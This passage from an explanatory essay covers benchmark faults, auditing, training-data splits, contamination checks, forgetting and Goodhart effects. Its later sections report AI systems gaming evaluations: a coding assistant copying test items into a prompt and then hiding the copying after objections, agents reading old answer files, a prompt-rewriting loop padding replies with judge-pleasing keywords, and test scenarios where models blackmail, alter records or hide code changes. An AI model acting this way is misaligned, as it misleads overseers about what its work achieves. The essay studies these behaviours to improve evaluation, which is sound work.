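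The best system, Claude Opus 5, fails only four of the 642 remaining tasks. Its developers would have learned very little about its coding from most of the tasks it failed before the repair. However, the high score may be partly due to memorization, because the original fixes were public before the models were trained, as Dan and colleagues acknowledge.

### FrontierMath

These faults also occur in problems written specifically for a benchmark, not only in tasks collected from old software projects. Mathematicians wrote and checked original problems for FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and that a human review would follow. The human review found more faulty problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new edition corrects 135 problems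 and drops another 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

Scores rose for all models on the corrected edition, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the models' ranking stayed similar. The old edition was therefore probably good enough for choosing the best model, but it would have badly misled anyone who used it to find out what a model still got wrong.

Careful writing reduces the risk of faults in a benchmark but doesn't remove it. *TestJack* (2026) finds that 29 of the 113 tasks in DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, leave a requirement unclear, even though its authors wrote the prompts from scratch and reviewed them. The invented team also wrote its own items and has no reason to assume they are better.

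### Faults among the passes

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributed a smaller share of failures to the model than the other audits did. Physicists reviewed 250 questions, drawn from four benchmarks, on which graders had rejected the answers of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They blamed the question or its reference answer in 57.2% of cases, the grader in 38%, and the model in the remaining 12 cases (4.8%). One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

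Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty questions they had found in these four benchmarks and tested the models again. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. But they had reviewed only questions that the model failed, so wrong answers that a grader accepted still count as correct. An audit of this kind can raise the score but never lower it, because it can only remove failures or turn them into passes.

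A benchmark can have many faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post about an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, reports many tests that barely checked the required function. One task was to let people register without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one, so neither checked the change. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed fixes that had passed the tests and would not have merged many of them.

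SWE-bench Verified allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of error. If every fix that passed the loosened tests were correct, the typical leading entry would gain 45 of the 500 tasks, or 9 points. Aggarwal and Hu also cite an earlier project, SWE-ABS, whose stricter tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the leading entries had passed. These entries solve about three quarters of the tasks, so the stricter tests would lower their scores by around 15 points. Both figures are uncertain, since loosened tests let through some bad fixes and stricter tests may reject some good ones. Even so, a researcher would conclude that the benchmark understates what models can do after checking only failures, or that it overstates this after checking only passes.

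Checking only one model's failures also biases comparisons between models. If M1 alone failed 30 items on edition B, a review of M2's failures would not include them. Any faulty items among them would stay in the benchmark and lower only M1's score.

### Auditing edition B

The invented team should review every item that either snapshot failed and a random sample of those that both passed. It should mix the two sets and hide the judge's verdicts, because reviewers who know that M2 failed an item may look harder for faults in the item.

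Two people should review each item separately. Each should read the user's message and decide what a good reply would have to do before looking at the reference answer and the model's reply. OpenAI's engineers did something similar on SWE-bench Pro, forming their own view before reading the automated analysis. In the physics audit, reviewers could see an AI-written review, which may have drawn them towards the same conclusion. They still disagreed on 56 of the 196 questions that two people reviewed. In 34 of those 56, they agreed that the model was not at fault and disagreed only about whether to blame the question or the grader.

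The team should record such disagreements and let reviewers choose more than one label or none. If a user calls a tomato a vegetable, for example, sensible people may disagree about whether the assistant should correct the user. A majority vote would produce a label but hide that the team has not decided what it wants. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a revision of Humanity's Last Exam, puts 689 of the 2,500 questions in a separate set marked uncertain. The invented team could do the same and report a range. If reviewers agreed on the 50 faulty items but could not settle another 20 of M2's failures, its score would be 82.1% with those 20 counted as failures and 83.9% with them excluded.

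The judge also needs checking. In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) compared two AI judges on a set of olympiad mathematics problems. The judges disagreed about 338 of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of these cases and found 14 faults in the problems or reference answers. In the remaining cases, the benchmark's original judge was wrong 96.4% of the time.

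Checking the replies that judges disagree on is an efficient way to find errors, but it misses the errors that judges share. For example, some of the problems referred to a missing picture, and both judges marked models wrong for pointing this out. The invented team therefore also needs people to grade a random sample of passes and failures. If they read 100 of M2's 780 passes and decide that four should have failed, that suggests about 31 undeserved passes in total, which would bring the score on the 950 sound items back down from 82.1% to 78.8%. With a sample of only 100 replies, the true number of undeserved passes could be anywhere from about 12 to 77.

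AI reviewers can make these checks cheaper, but the share of their flags that are false depends on the share of reviewed items that are faulty. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of AI judges caught 89% of tasks known to be faulty and wrongly flagged 4% of tasks known to be fine. At those rates, a similar pair reviewing all of edition B would flag about 45 faulty items and 38 sound ones, so almost half of its flags would be false. If it reviewed only M2's failures, it would flag the same 45 faulty items and only about 7 sound ones. The judges' rates were measured on clear-cut coding tasks and would probably be worse on borderline messages. Dan and colleagues had engineers check every flag, and the engineers rejected the flags on 45 of 200 tasks.

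When the team repairs an item, it should add any missing information before it considers accepting more answers, since a looser rule may let bad replies through. Dan and colleagues had engineers rewrite task instructions, then gave each rewrite to a second engineer who had not seen the original task or its solution. They kept the rewrite only if the second engineer's program passed the hidden tests. The repaired benchmark is a new edition, so the team must then run both snapshots on it.

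### What a wrong label teaches

Fine-tuning M2 on an out-of-date answer, such as the name of a former mayor, trains it to contradict users who are right. Faulty coding tasks can also train a model to give wrong answers. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a project whose developers accidentally made an "is not one of" check behave like "is one of". They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark kept the old tests. Reinforcement learning on that task would reward a model for reproducing the bug and penalize correct code.

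An arbitrary requirement does a different kind of damage, because it can teach the model an answer that is useful only on that test. The description of the date-picking problem gives no reason to answer "0-0-0", so a model can produce it only by guessing or remembering. In reinforcement learning, such an item has little effect while every attempt fails, because every attempt gets the same reward. Once an attempt happens to pass, training makes that answer more likely.

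Some bad labels do more harm than others. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that pairs of answers with no clear winner may still be usable as training data, because the noise averages out over many examples. Errors in the same direction do not average out. If most of edition B's 50 faulty items wrongly require a correction, nearly a quarter of the proposed training set would push M2 towards correcting people who are right. Any faulty items that M2 still failed would also return in the next round of training. If M2 had learned to pass them, its score would rise and the team might mistake that for progress.

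## Choosing what to train on and what to hold back

After setting aside the faulty items, the invented team has 170 failures that are M2's own, but retraining may still be the wrong remedy. In the talk summarized by hamel.dev, Will Brown and Florian Brand advise developers to leave fine-tuning until last, after reading the model's transcripts, repairing the evaluation, and improving the prompt, the harness and retrieval (fetching relevant documents for the model to read). If M2 names a former mayor because its training data are old, a search tool will keep its answers current after the next election, which retraining won't do. If M2 can recognize false claims but tends not to mention them, one line in the system prompt may be enough, as it was for GPT-5's advice restraint.

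Brown and Brand would start further training only if a program can verify correct answers and the model scores above 0 and below 100. The score condition makes sense for reinforcement learning, which needs some attempts to succeed. Requiring automatic verification is too strict for the invented team, which can write good replies for M2 to imitate even if no program can check them.

A team that tries many prompts and keeps the one that scores best on edition B can also overfit to that test, so it needs held-back items even if it never changes the model's weights.

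### Four kinds of training data

Suppose most of the failures remain with a new prompt. In one, a user asks for a hotel in Sydney near Australia's national parliament, and M2 recommends a hotel without mentioning that the parliament is in Canberra.

The team could train M2 on this item with a good reply. M2 would learn what to answer to this message, and perhaps where the parliament is. Adding paraphrases of the message would make what M2 learns depend less on the exact wording. New cases of the same kind, such as a request for a restaurant near the White House in New York, could teach M2 to check the places that users mention. The team could also build cases from a diagnosis, but it would first have to find out why M2 didn't correct the mistake. If earlier training had rewarded replies for sticking to the question, the team would write cases in which a good reply goes beyond the question.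 Some of these would contain no false claim, such as a question about the fastest road to an airport on a day when the airport is closed.

Training on paraphrased items does not always generalize better than training on the originals. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained the open model Olmo 3 on half of MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Training on the exact items raised accuracy by 16.6 points on that half and 2.4 points on the other. Training on semantic duplicates, which pose an equivalent problem in different words, raised it by 8.7 and 7.2 points. But the standard errors are about 3.5 points. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, exact and rewritten items both raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves.

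*EvalTree* (2025) offers some evidence for writing new cases aimed at a weakness. It describes a tool that sorts a benchmark's items into a tree of skills and picks out branches where the model does significantly worse than a chosen threshold. Another model then writes new problems for those branches. On a mathematics benchmark and a data-science one, training on these problems helped more than training on generic new problems, and slightly more than training on items drawn from the benchmark itself. The tool identifies what a model is bad at but not the cause. The problem-writing model also received five benchmark items each time, so its problems were probably quite similar to them.

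In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic compared training on near-copies of a test with training on data much less like it. The test scenarios give the model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of them. After training on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well, it misbehaved in 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much of this data, about 85 million tokens (word fragments), it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same improvement from only 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice.

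The comparison can't separate the effect of the different scenarios from that of better replies, because the researchers produced the replies in the advice data and the near-copies differently. A model had rewritten every reply in the advice data to fit Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. Without that rewriting, the rate was 19%, barely better than before training. The comparison does show that a few well-written examples can beat a great many mediocre ones, which is encouraging for a team with only 170 failures.

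Kutasov and colleagues also tested their suspicion that Claude's safety training had failed to carry over to tasks with tools because it consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to existing training chats, although the tools were useless for the requests. The model's behaviour in the test scenarios then improved somewhat faster during training, as would be expected if they were right.

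### Matched pairs

A matched pair is two cases that differ only in the feature that should change the answer. If the user asks for a hotel in Canberra near the parliament, the implied claim that the parliament is in Canberra is true, and M2 should simply recommend a hotel. If a team trains only on false claims, the assistant may learn to object whenever a message mentions a place. Adding the true version of each message removes that shortcut. *PairCFR* (2024) uses a well-known collection of matched pairs, built from 2,440 film review texts that annotators revised to reverse each verdict.

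Other pairs differ only in a detail that should not affect the answer. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, took multiple-choice questions and added a statement that the user preferred a wrong answer. They then trained each model to answer as it had without the statement. The models followed users' wrong suggestions less often, and their accuracy on ordinary questions did not fall. Training on replies from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, gave worse results in almost every comparison. The invented team should therefore be wary of reusing old replies, which may also follow guidelines the team has since changed.

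But users are sometimes right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, trained two small models with four versions of this method and tested them with both correct and wrong hints. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. All the training hints came before the question, and when they moved the hints to the end of the prompt, two of the versions removed less than a tenth of the harmful effect. A test with only wrong hints in the usual position would have missed both problems.

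About 80% of the training hints were wrong, so ignoring hints was a good strategy. Yet when Gupta and colleagues made one method's target answer depend on whether the hint was right, they mostly weakened the training's effect. Balanced pairs may therefore not be enough to teach M2 when to agree. The invented team has one advantage, since M2 often knows whether a user's claim is true, whereas the models in Gupta and colleagues' study faced questions they could not answer. The team should still hold back pairs with true and false claims, and vary where in the message the claim appears.

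### Splitting the failures

The invented team sorts its 170 failures by likely cause and then splits them:

| Likely cause | Failures | Trained on | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user makes the claim in passing | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| The user claims expertise | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| The claim is in a document the user pastes | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 170 | 85 | 85 |

The 45 held-back items in the top two rows test whether M2 can handle new cases of a kind it has trained on, and the 40 pasted documents test whether the training carries over to a kind it hasn't trained on. If M2 improves on the 45 items but not on the 40, it has learned something useful but also needs training on pasted documents.

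These causes are guesses until the team tests them. For example, the team can move a false claim from a pasted document into the user's own message and see whether M2 now corrects it. The team should also avoid splitting the failures into dozens of small groups, because M2 would look unusually weak on some of them by chance. EvalTree's statistical tests have this problem because they do not correct for the number of branches they examine.

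Benchmark writers often produce several versions of the same message, and a random split will put some in the training set and some in the held-out set. If 15 of the 45 held-out items have a near-copy in the training data, a model that has memorized its training replies could pass a third of the 45 without learning anything more general. The team should keep all versions of a message in the same set, and likewise keep the two halves of any matched pair together. Different messages about the same fact also belong in the same set, since a model that has learned where Australia's parliament is will do better on all the messages about it.

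Held-back items may have too much in common with the training items if both come from the same benchmark. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained on half of MuSR, accuracy on the unseen half rose from 66% to about 87%, but accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed at about 28%. They call this shallow generalization. They acknowledge that the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model was close to guessing on the detective puzzles and a modest gain in skill might not have raised its score. Still, a rise on held-back items from the same source could mean only that the model has learned their common format, so it is a good idea to hold back a whole group.

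Information can also leak through people, because anyone who writes new training cases after reading all 170 failures may unintentionally imitate the held-back ones. One person should sort and split the failures, and the writers should see only the 85 chosen for training. The team also needs separate validation items for choosing between trained versions of M2.

### Checking for overlap

Once the writers have finished their cases, the team has to check them against the held-back items. The simplest check looks for long identical spans, often of 13 words or word fragments, but a small edit can defeat it. If the tenth word of a 20-word message is changed, the two versions no longer share a 13-word span, because every span of that length includes the tenth word.

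A near-duplicate check uses shorter spans. If A and B are the sets of five-word spans in two texts, their Jaccard similarity is

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

the number of spans they share divided by the number of different spans in both together. The two 20-word messages share 11 of 21 spans, so J is 0.52, and the check would flag them. Another method, TF-IDF, compares how often each word occurs, giving more weight to rare words, and so tolerates changes in word order.

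Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used all of these methods to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 evaluation instances from 12 benchmark groups. No pair shared a span of 13 word-like tokens. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.006 and the highest TF-IDF similarity was 0.083. They then had a language model read both descriptions in full for 190 pairs, made up of the most similar pairs and some that shared short mathematical expressions. The model flagged none of them.

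This is good evidence that nobody had copied benchmark tasks into the training set with light edits, but weaker evidence against deeper overlap. The model read only 190 of about 5 million possible pairs, and the researchers had selected all 190 by shared words or symbols. A thoroughly reworded task would probably not have been among them. More than half of the evaluation instances were mathematics problems, which were unlikely to resemble tasks about repairing servers. The audit also covered only task descriptions, not the example solutions, which another model had produced, or the starting model's training data.

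Spiesberger and colleagues instead searched Olmo 3's training data for problems with similar meanings. They found candidates using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a model judge whether each was a real duplicate. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate. The filters that AI companies use to remove test items would each have caught at most 6.5% of the duplicates they found for CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and under 0.3% of those for MBPP. However, they count any training problem whose solution is enough to solve the test problem as a duplicate, which for simple exercises such as flattening a nested list includes a lot of ordinary programming practice. Training on MBPP duplicates also taught the model something useful, since it raised accuracy on a different set of Python problems from 55% to 67%.

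Some overlaps call for human judgement. *CROP* (2026) checked its training data against the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 and found seven exact matches, as well as one pair of equations that differed only in a sign (z⁴ + z² + 1 = 0 and z⁴ − z² + 1 = 0). The answers differ but the method is much the same, so *CROP* removed that problem from the test too.

An overly strict filter discards useful data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which describes a model for detecting attacks on chatbots, reports that a rule based on four-character spans removed 92–96% of the candidate training examples. A stricter rule for near matches removed too many harmless Russian messages that were paired with similar harmful ones for balance. The looser checks could not detect translated test items.

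The invented team can be more thorough because its 85 held-back items and thousand new training cases make only 85,000 pairs, so a model can check every one. The team should also plant known paraphrases and translations of the held-back items among the training cases to see how many the model catches.

### Forgetting

Training on new cases can damage abilities the model already had, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Riemer, Miehling and colleagues, 2025) found that forgetting could be severe even with small datasets, few training steps, and a method that trains less than 1% as many parameters as the model contains.

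One remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes mixing part of the starting model's original post-training data with replies generated by the unmodified model. Most companies do not publish their training data, so Riemer and colleagues used ordinary web text as a substitute, and it worked well. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), replay of a model's own output completely prevented forgetting, though the model was tiny and its tasks were simple, such as sorting digits.

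The other remedy is to penalize the new model for moving away from the old one. In Riemer and colleagues' version, training minimizes the average over the new examples of

L(x, y*) + β · D_KL(π_new(·|x) ‖ π_old(·|x)).

Here x is the user's message, y* is the desired reply, and L measures how unlikely the model is to give that reply. The functions π_new and π_old give the probabilities that the new and old models assign to each possible reply. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far apart they are:

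D_KL = Σ π_new(y|x) · ln(π_new(y|x) / π_old(y|x)), summed over all replies y.

The penalty is zero when the models behave identically. The coefficient β sets its strength, so a high β protects old behaviour but makes new behaviour harder to learn.

Suppose M2 corrects a certain false claim 20% of the time. If "corrects" and "doesn't correct" are treated as the only two replies, raising the rate to 60% gives a divergence of 0.38, and raising it to 90% gives 1.15. So on a failed case, the penalty works against the improvement the team wants. Riemer and colleagues found values of β that reduced forgetting without preventing learning, but the team could also apply the penalty only to messages M2 already handles well. *Forgetting in Language Models* did this with replayed data and found slightly less forgetting than with plain replay.

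The divergence can also warn the team about forgetting. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained with reinforcement learning forgot less than models trained with supervised fine-tuning when both performed equally well on the new task. The divergence between the old and new models on that task predicted how much a model forgot, explaining 96% of the variation in a small image experiment and 71% in language models. The team can therefore estimate the risk without listing everything M2 might forget. But the team can't tell from this general trend whether M2 has stopped agreeing with users who are right, so it has to test that separately.

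*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also reports less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but the choice of example replies may matter as much as the training method. In an image experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues chose the correct labels closest to the old model's behaviour, and supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. This suggests that the invented team should edit M2's own replies to add the missing correction, rather than have someone write new ones in a different style. The team should also check any old M2 replies it reuses in training, because they include the omissions it is trying to fix.

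### Whether to train on every known failure

Suppose that in one of the 170 failures, a user states a dangerously high maximum dose of a painkiller and M2's reply doesn't mention the error. Many people would think it irresponsible to leave this failure out of training just to keep the test clean, because the developer would know about the problem and the next user with the same mistaken belief could be hurt. Kutasov and colleagues agree that training directly on the problem is sensible for some narrow faults, such as susceptibility to a particular jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safety training).

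They take a different view of broad faults. Training on scenarios close to their blackmail test lowered the measured rate of misbehaviour but did not improve results on a wider automated assessment. The test had become less informative, and the underlying problem largely remained. A developer that trains on every failure it finds can lose its means of detecting a fault and wrongly conclude that it has fixed the fault.

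Much of this disagreement depends on how much one test item adds to training. Training on the painkiller message mainly protects users who send something very similar. Protecting everyone else takes many cases about medicines and doses, which the team can write without using the item itself. Holding back single items therefore does users little harm as long as training covers their kind well, but holding back a whole group, such as the 40 pasted documents, could do much more.

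As a compromise, the team can train on the failures and write replacements for the test, but this takes a lot of writing. M2 fails about 18% of sound items, so the team would have to write roughly 475 new ones to find 85 new failures, or fewer if the writers concentrated on M2's weak areas. The replacements may also be easier or harder than the originals, as the new ImageNet test sets were, so the team has to run the old M2 on them as well. If the writers only reword old items, the new test will have the same weakness as a random split.

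For broad faults, good replacement tests may have to look quite different from the old one. After Claude had largely stopped blackmailing people in the original test, Anthropic explored other simulated workplaces and found agents altering records and hiding a code change. Finding such cases takes far more work than changing the names in an old scenario.

The invented team can get most of what both sides want by training twice. It first does a trial run, training on the 85 chosen failures and related new cases, and checks whether M2 improves on the 85 it held back, especially the pasted documents. Improvement there would be evidence that the training method works. The team then trains the release version on all 170 failures and tests it on newly written items, since the trial run can't show how the final model behaves. Meanwhile, a line in the system prompt about checking doses can give users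 some protection within a day. If that isn't enough and the harm is serious, the team should skip the trial run, train on everything, and accept that it won't know how well the training worked until it has written the new test items.

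## How a score can rise while the behaviour stays the same

The invented team now finishes its trial run, and the retrained model scores higher on edition B than M2 did. The gain may combine several effects:

score gain = item-specific part + format-specific part + shift along a trade-off + noise and selection + general improvement

With made-up numbers, a gain of 12 points might break down like this:

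| Part of the gain | Points | Where else it would appear |
|---|---|---|
| Item-specific | 4 | Only on the same messages or close copies |
| Format-specific | 3 | On new messages in the benchmark's style |
| Shift along a trade-off | 2 | On any false claims, but with more wrong corrections of true ones |
| Noise and selection | 1 | Nowhere |
| General improvement | 2 | On any false claims, with no extra wrong corrections |

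Only the 2 points of general improvement count fully towards the team's standard. The shift towards correcting people more often counts only if the model used to do so too rarely. The model would gain 7 points on new items in the benchmark's style but 4 with users who write differently, and half of those 4 points would come with more wrong corrections of people who are right. General improvement can be negative if the model gets worse at telling true claims from false ones, even while the other parts raise its score.

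General improvement and item-specific gains can overlap, because the model may have memorized a reply that it could now work out anyway. An item can pass only once, so such a pass counts only as general improvement. The item-specific part is therefore the gain on the training items minus the gain on equivalent items left out of training.

The score alone can't separate these parts. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) calls an undetected failure incidental if a measurement nobody has set up would reveal it, and structural if no available signal would. Most of the problems here are incidental, since the team can write new items, vary their style and add true claims.

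### Memorized answers

If the model learned nothing except acceptable replies to its 85 training items, its score on the 950 sound items would rise from 82.1% to 91.1%. Only users who sent something very close to one of those 85 messages would benefit.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation, a form of causal Goodhart. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades, which moves the measure without teaching the pupils anything.

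*BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of agents that take shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, lists near-duplicate items as one way for test information to reach a model. It also lists repeated scoring on the same held-out set, which can leak test information even if no test item enters the training data.

An AI assistant can also copy test items without the developer noticing. In 2026 a developer asked a coding assistant to fix the failing tests of a small text classifier by adding new and varied examples to its prompt. Many of the tests then passed, but the assistant had copied them into the prompt. When the developer objected, the assistant copied them again in a less obvious way and followed the instruction only after several more complaints.

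The developer then tried a similar request involving a spam classifier 20 times on each of four models. Qwen3-coder added copies or near-copies of test messages in 15 runs and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did, although some of Sonnet's examples closely followed the test messages' templates. When asked to replace the copied examples, Qwen3-coder kept copying in 4 of its 15 cases. These rates come from one small task and may not apply to others. Still, the invented team should hide the held-back failures from any AI system that writes training cases, as it does from human writers.

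Agents with access to files can look up the answers. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running automated loops in which one model rewrites another's prompt to raise its score. In early runs, agents analysing contracts found old result files that contained the expected answers, and passed all 47 cases. Without tools or the old files, they passed 68.1% of them. A faulty case exposed the cheating, because passing it required the agent to report a full stop as a serious violation, which no honest analysis would do.

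### Cues, formats and practice

Benchmark writers have habits that a model can learn. For example, most of edition B's false claims might follow the word "since", as in "Since the parliament is in Sydney, which hotels are nearby?" A model that learned to challenge whatever follows "since" would score higher without knowing more facts or checking claims any better. It would also do well on new items by the same writers.

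Training on the test can instead teach a real skill that is narrower than the standard. Suppose the false claim appears in the opening sentence in 90% of test items, but only 30% of false claims from real users appear there. If training raises the correction rate for opening sentences from 80% to 95% and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 points, while the correction rate for real users rises by only 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points. The other 9 points come from the benchmark's format.

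Manheim and Garrabrant give a closely parallel example of causal Goodhart. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are good at taking tests. If a teacher trains test-taking skills, scores on both tests may rise, but each score then predicts the other less well. They add that the overall outcome need not get worse, but further training of this kind may achieve less.

Practice on test-like tasks also makes it harder to tell what a model has learned. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks for agents that learn from experience, warns that if the training tasks directly demonstrate the test procedure, an improvement may only mean that the agent is reusing a template. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test, a lack of improvement doesn't show that the agent can't learn. *GDPevo* therefore spreads a set of rules across five training tasks and recombines them in five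 test tasks. The invented team could do something similar by training on false claims made in passing and on claims from self-described experts, then testing on messages that contain both.

### Correcting or refusing more often

A model can also raise its score by changing how readily it objects. In a simple mathematical model, the assistant assigns each claim a level of suspicion and corrects the user when that level exceeds a threshold t. Suspicion is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for true claims and 3 for false ones. The assistant corrects a share Φ(3 − t) of false claims and wrongly corrects a share Φ(−t) of true ones.

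With t = 2.08, the assistant corrects 82.1% of false claims and 1.9% of true ones. Lowering t to 1.5 raises these shares to 93.3% and 6.7%. On a benchmark that contains only false claims, this change raises the score by 11 points, although the assistant is no better at telling true claims from false ones.

The number of wrong corrections depends on how often users are right. If 50 of every 1,000 claims are false, the lower threshold catches about 6 more of them and wrongly corrects about 46 more true ones. That makes the lower threshold worse for small talk about geography but possibly better for painkiller doses, where an unnecessary query does little harm and a missed error could kill someone. Refusing more requests of every kind involves the same trade-off, because the model also refuses more harmless ones.

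This is extremal Goodhart if training pushes the model so far that more objections no longer mean better behaviour. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Memorizing 85 replies would be an example of the weak form if the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same. An assistant that contradicts dozens of people to catch a few more errors shows the strong form.

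### Exploiting the judge's habits

If the judge tends to pass replies that contain the phrase "a common misconception", a model can score higher without correcting anyone. In reinforcement learning, attempts that happen to include the phrase receive higher rewards, so training makes the phrase more common, even in replies that never say what the misconception is.

Wahi reports a case from a system that reviewed contract clauses and explained its decisions. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the model rewriting the system's prompt added an instruction to open every explanation with a set paragraph full of those keywords. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in finding bad clauses did not change.

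This is causal Goodhart, like the answer-length example. Manheim and Garrabrant would also call it a cobra effect if the model counts as an agent responding to an incentive. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding them.

The obvious response is to improve the judge, but this is harder than it sounds. Wahi spent six rounds on a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5, measuring how often its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings and how far off they were on average:

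| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Lower maximum scores for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Lower maximum scores for a similar fault in user interfaces | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

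The changes to the rubric in rounds 2 to 5 produced no lasting improvement. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric the same but made the judge write its explanation before its score. A language model produces its output in order, so an explanation written after the score can only justify a number the judge has already given.

That mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The judge agreed with the reference on 25 directories in round 1, 23 in round 5 and 28 in round 6, so its best result was only three directories above its first. Wahi ran each version once. Human experts had rated only 15 of the directories, and a model tuned to match them had rated the other 39. All the models came from one family, and Wahi says that repeating the work with another family would be the most valuable follow-up.

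The same project shows how a judge can overfit to the cases used to improve it. One prompt reached 80% agreement on the 15 directories with human ratings, but 51.9% on all 54. Those 54 include the 15 used for tuning, so agreement on the other 39 was only about 41%. Some of the gap may arise because the ratings for those 39 came from a different source, but the 80% was clearly a poor guide to how the judge would do on other directories.

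In an early prototype, the loop improved the judge's measured accuracy by deleting its rubric. The judge then returned no ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 for every one. This was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt.

### Recognizing the test

If edition B's messages are short, tidy and free of earlier conversation, a model retrained on them could learn to check claims carefully in similar messages but let them pass unchecked in long, messy chats. This can happen without any intent to deceive. It would be adversarial Goodhart only if the model did it to serve an aim of its own, such as avoiding further retraining. The experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* could not cover deliberate manipulation because the models of 2022 were too weak for it.

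*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by a task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A request to handle something unusually dangerous may look like a test wherever it appears. If real users send similar requests, the model will be just as suspicious of them, so the test can still predict how it behaves in use. Clues that exist only in the test environment, such as a fake company's empty file system, are a bigger problem because the model won't find them in real use. A fresh parallel set in the same environment would contain the same clues, so it wouldn't solve the problem.

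These mechanisms match the four Goodhart variants only loosely. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional one is far from what the original law was about. The first objection has some force here, because the adversarial label could cover both a model that hides its behaviour and one that finds a phrase the judge scores highly, yet a better judge would help only with the second.

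### Choosing the best of twenty

Chance can raise a score even if training changes nothing. If the team trains twenty versions of the model, each with a true ability of 80%, and tests each on 200 items, the standard error of each score is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points.

The highest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring version should therefore score about 80 + 1.87 × 2.8 = 85.3%, which is 5.3 points above its true performance. Each score is an unbiased estimate, but reporting only the highest introduces a bias.

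The versions will usually differ somewhat in true ability, so part of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that isn't. With independent errors, it amounts to

expected overstatement = κ · e² / √(s² + e²),

where e is the standard error of each score, s is the spread of the versions' true abilities, and κ is the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws. For 4 versions κ is 1.03, for 16 it is 1.77, and for 20 it is 1.87. If the true abilities vary as much as the errors do, the overstatement in the example falls from 5.3 to 3.7 points.

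Errors are rarely independent, because the same items tend to be hard for different versions of a model. An error that all the versions share moves every score together and doesn't affect which version scores highest. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only about half of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain was specific to that candidate. With that share, and if the candidates were truly equal, the overstatement in the example would again be about 3.7 points.

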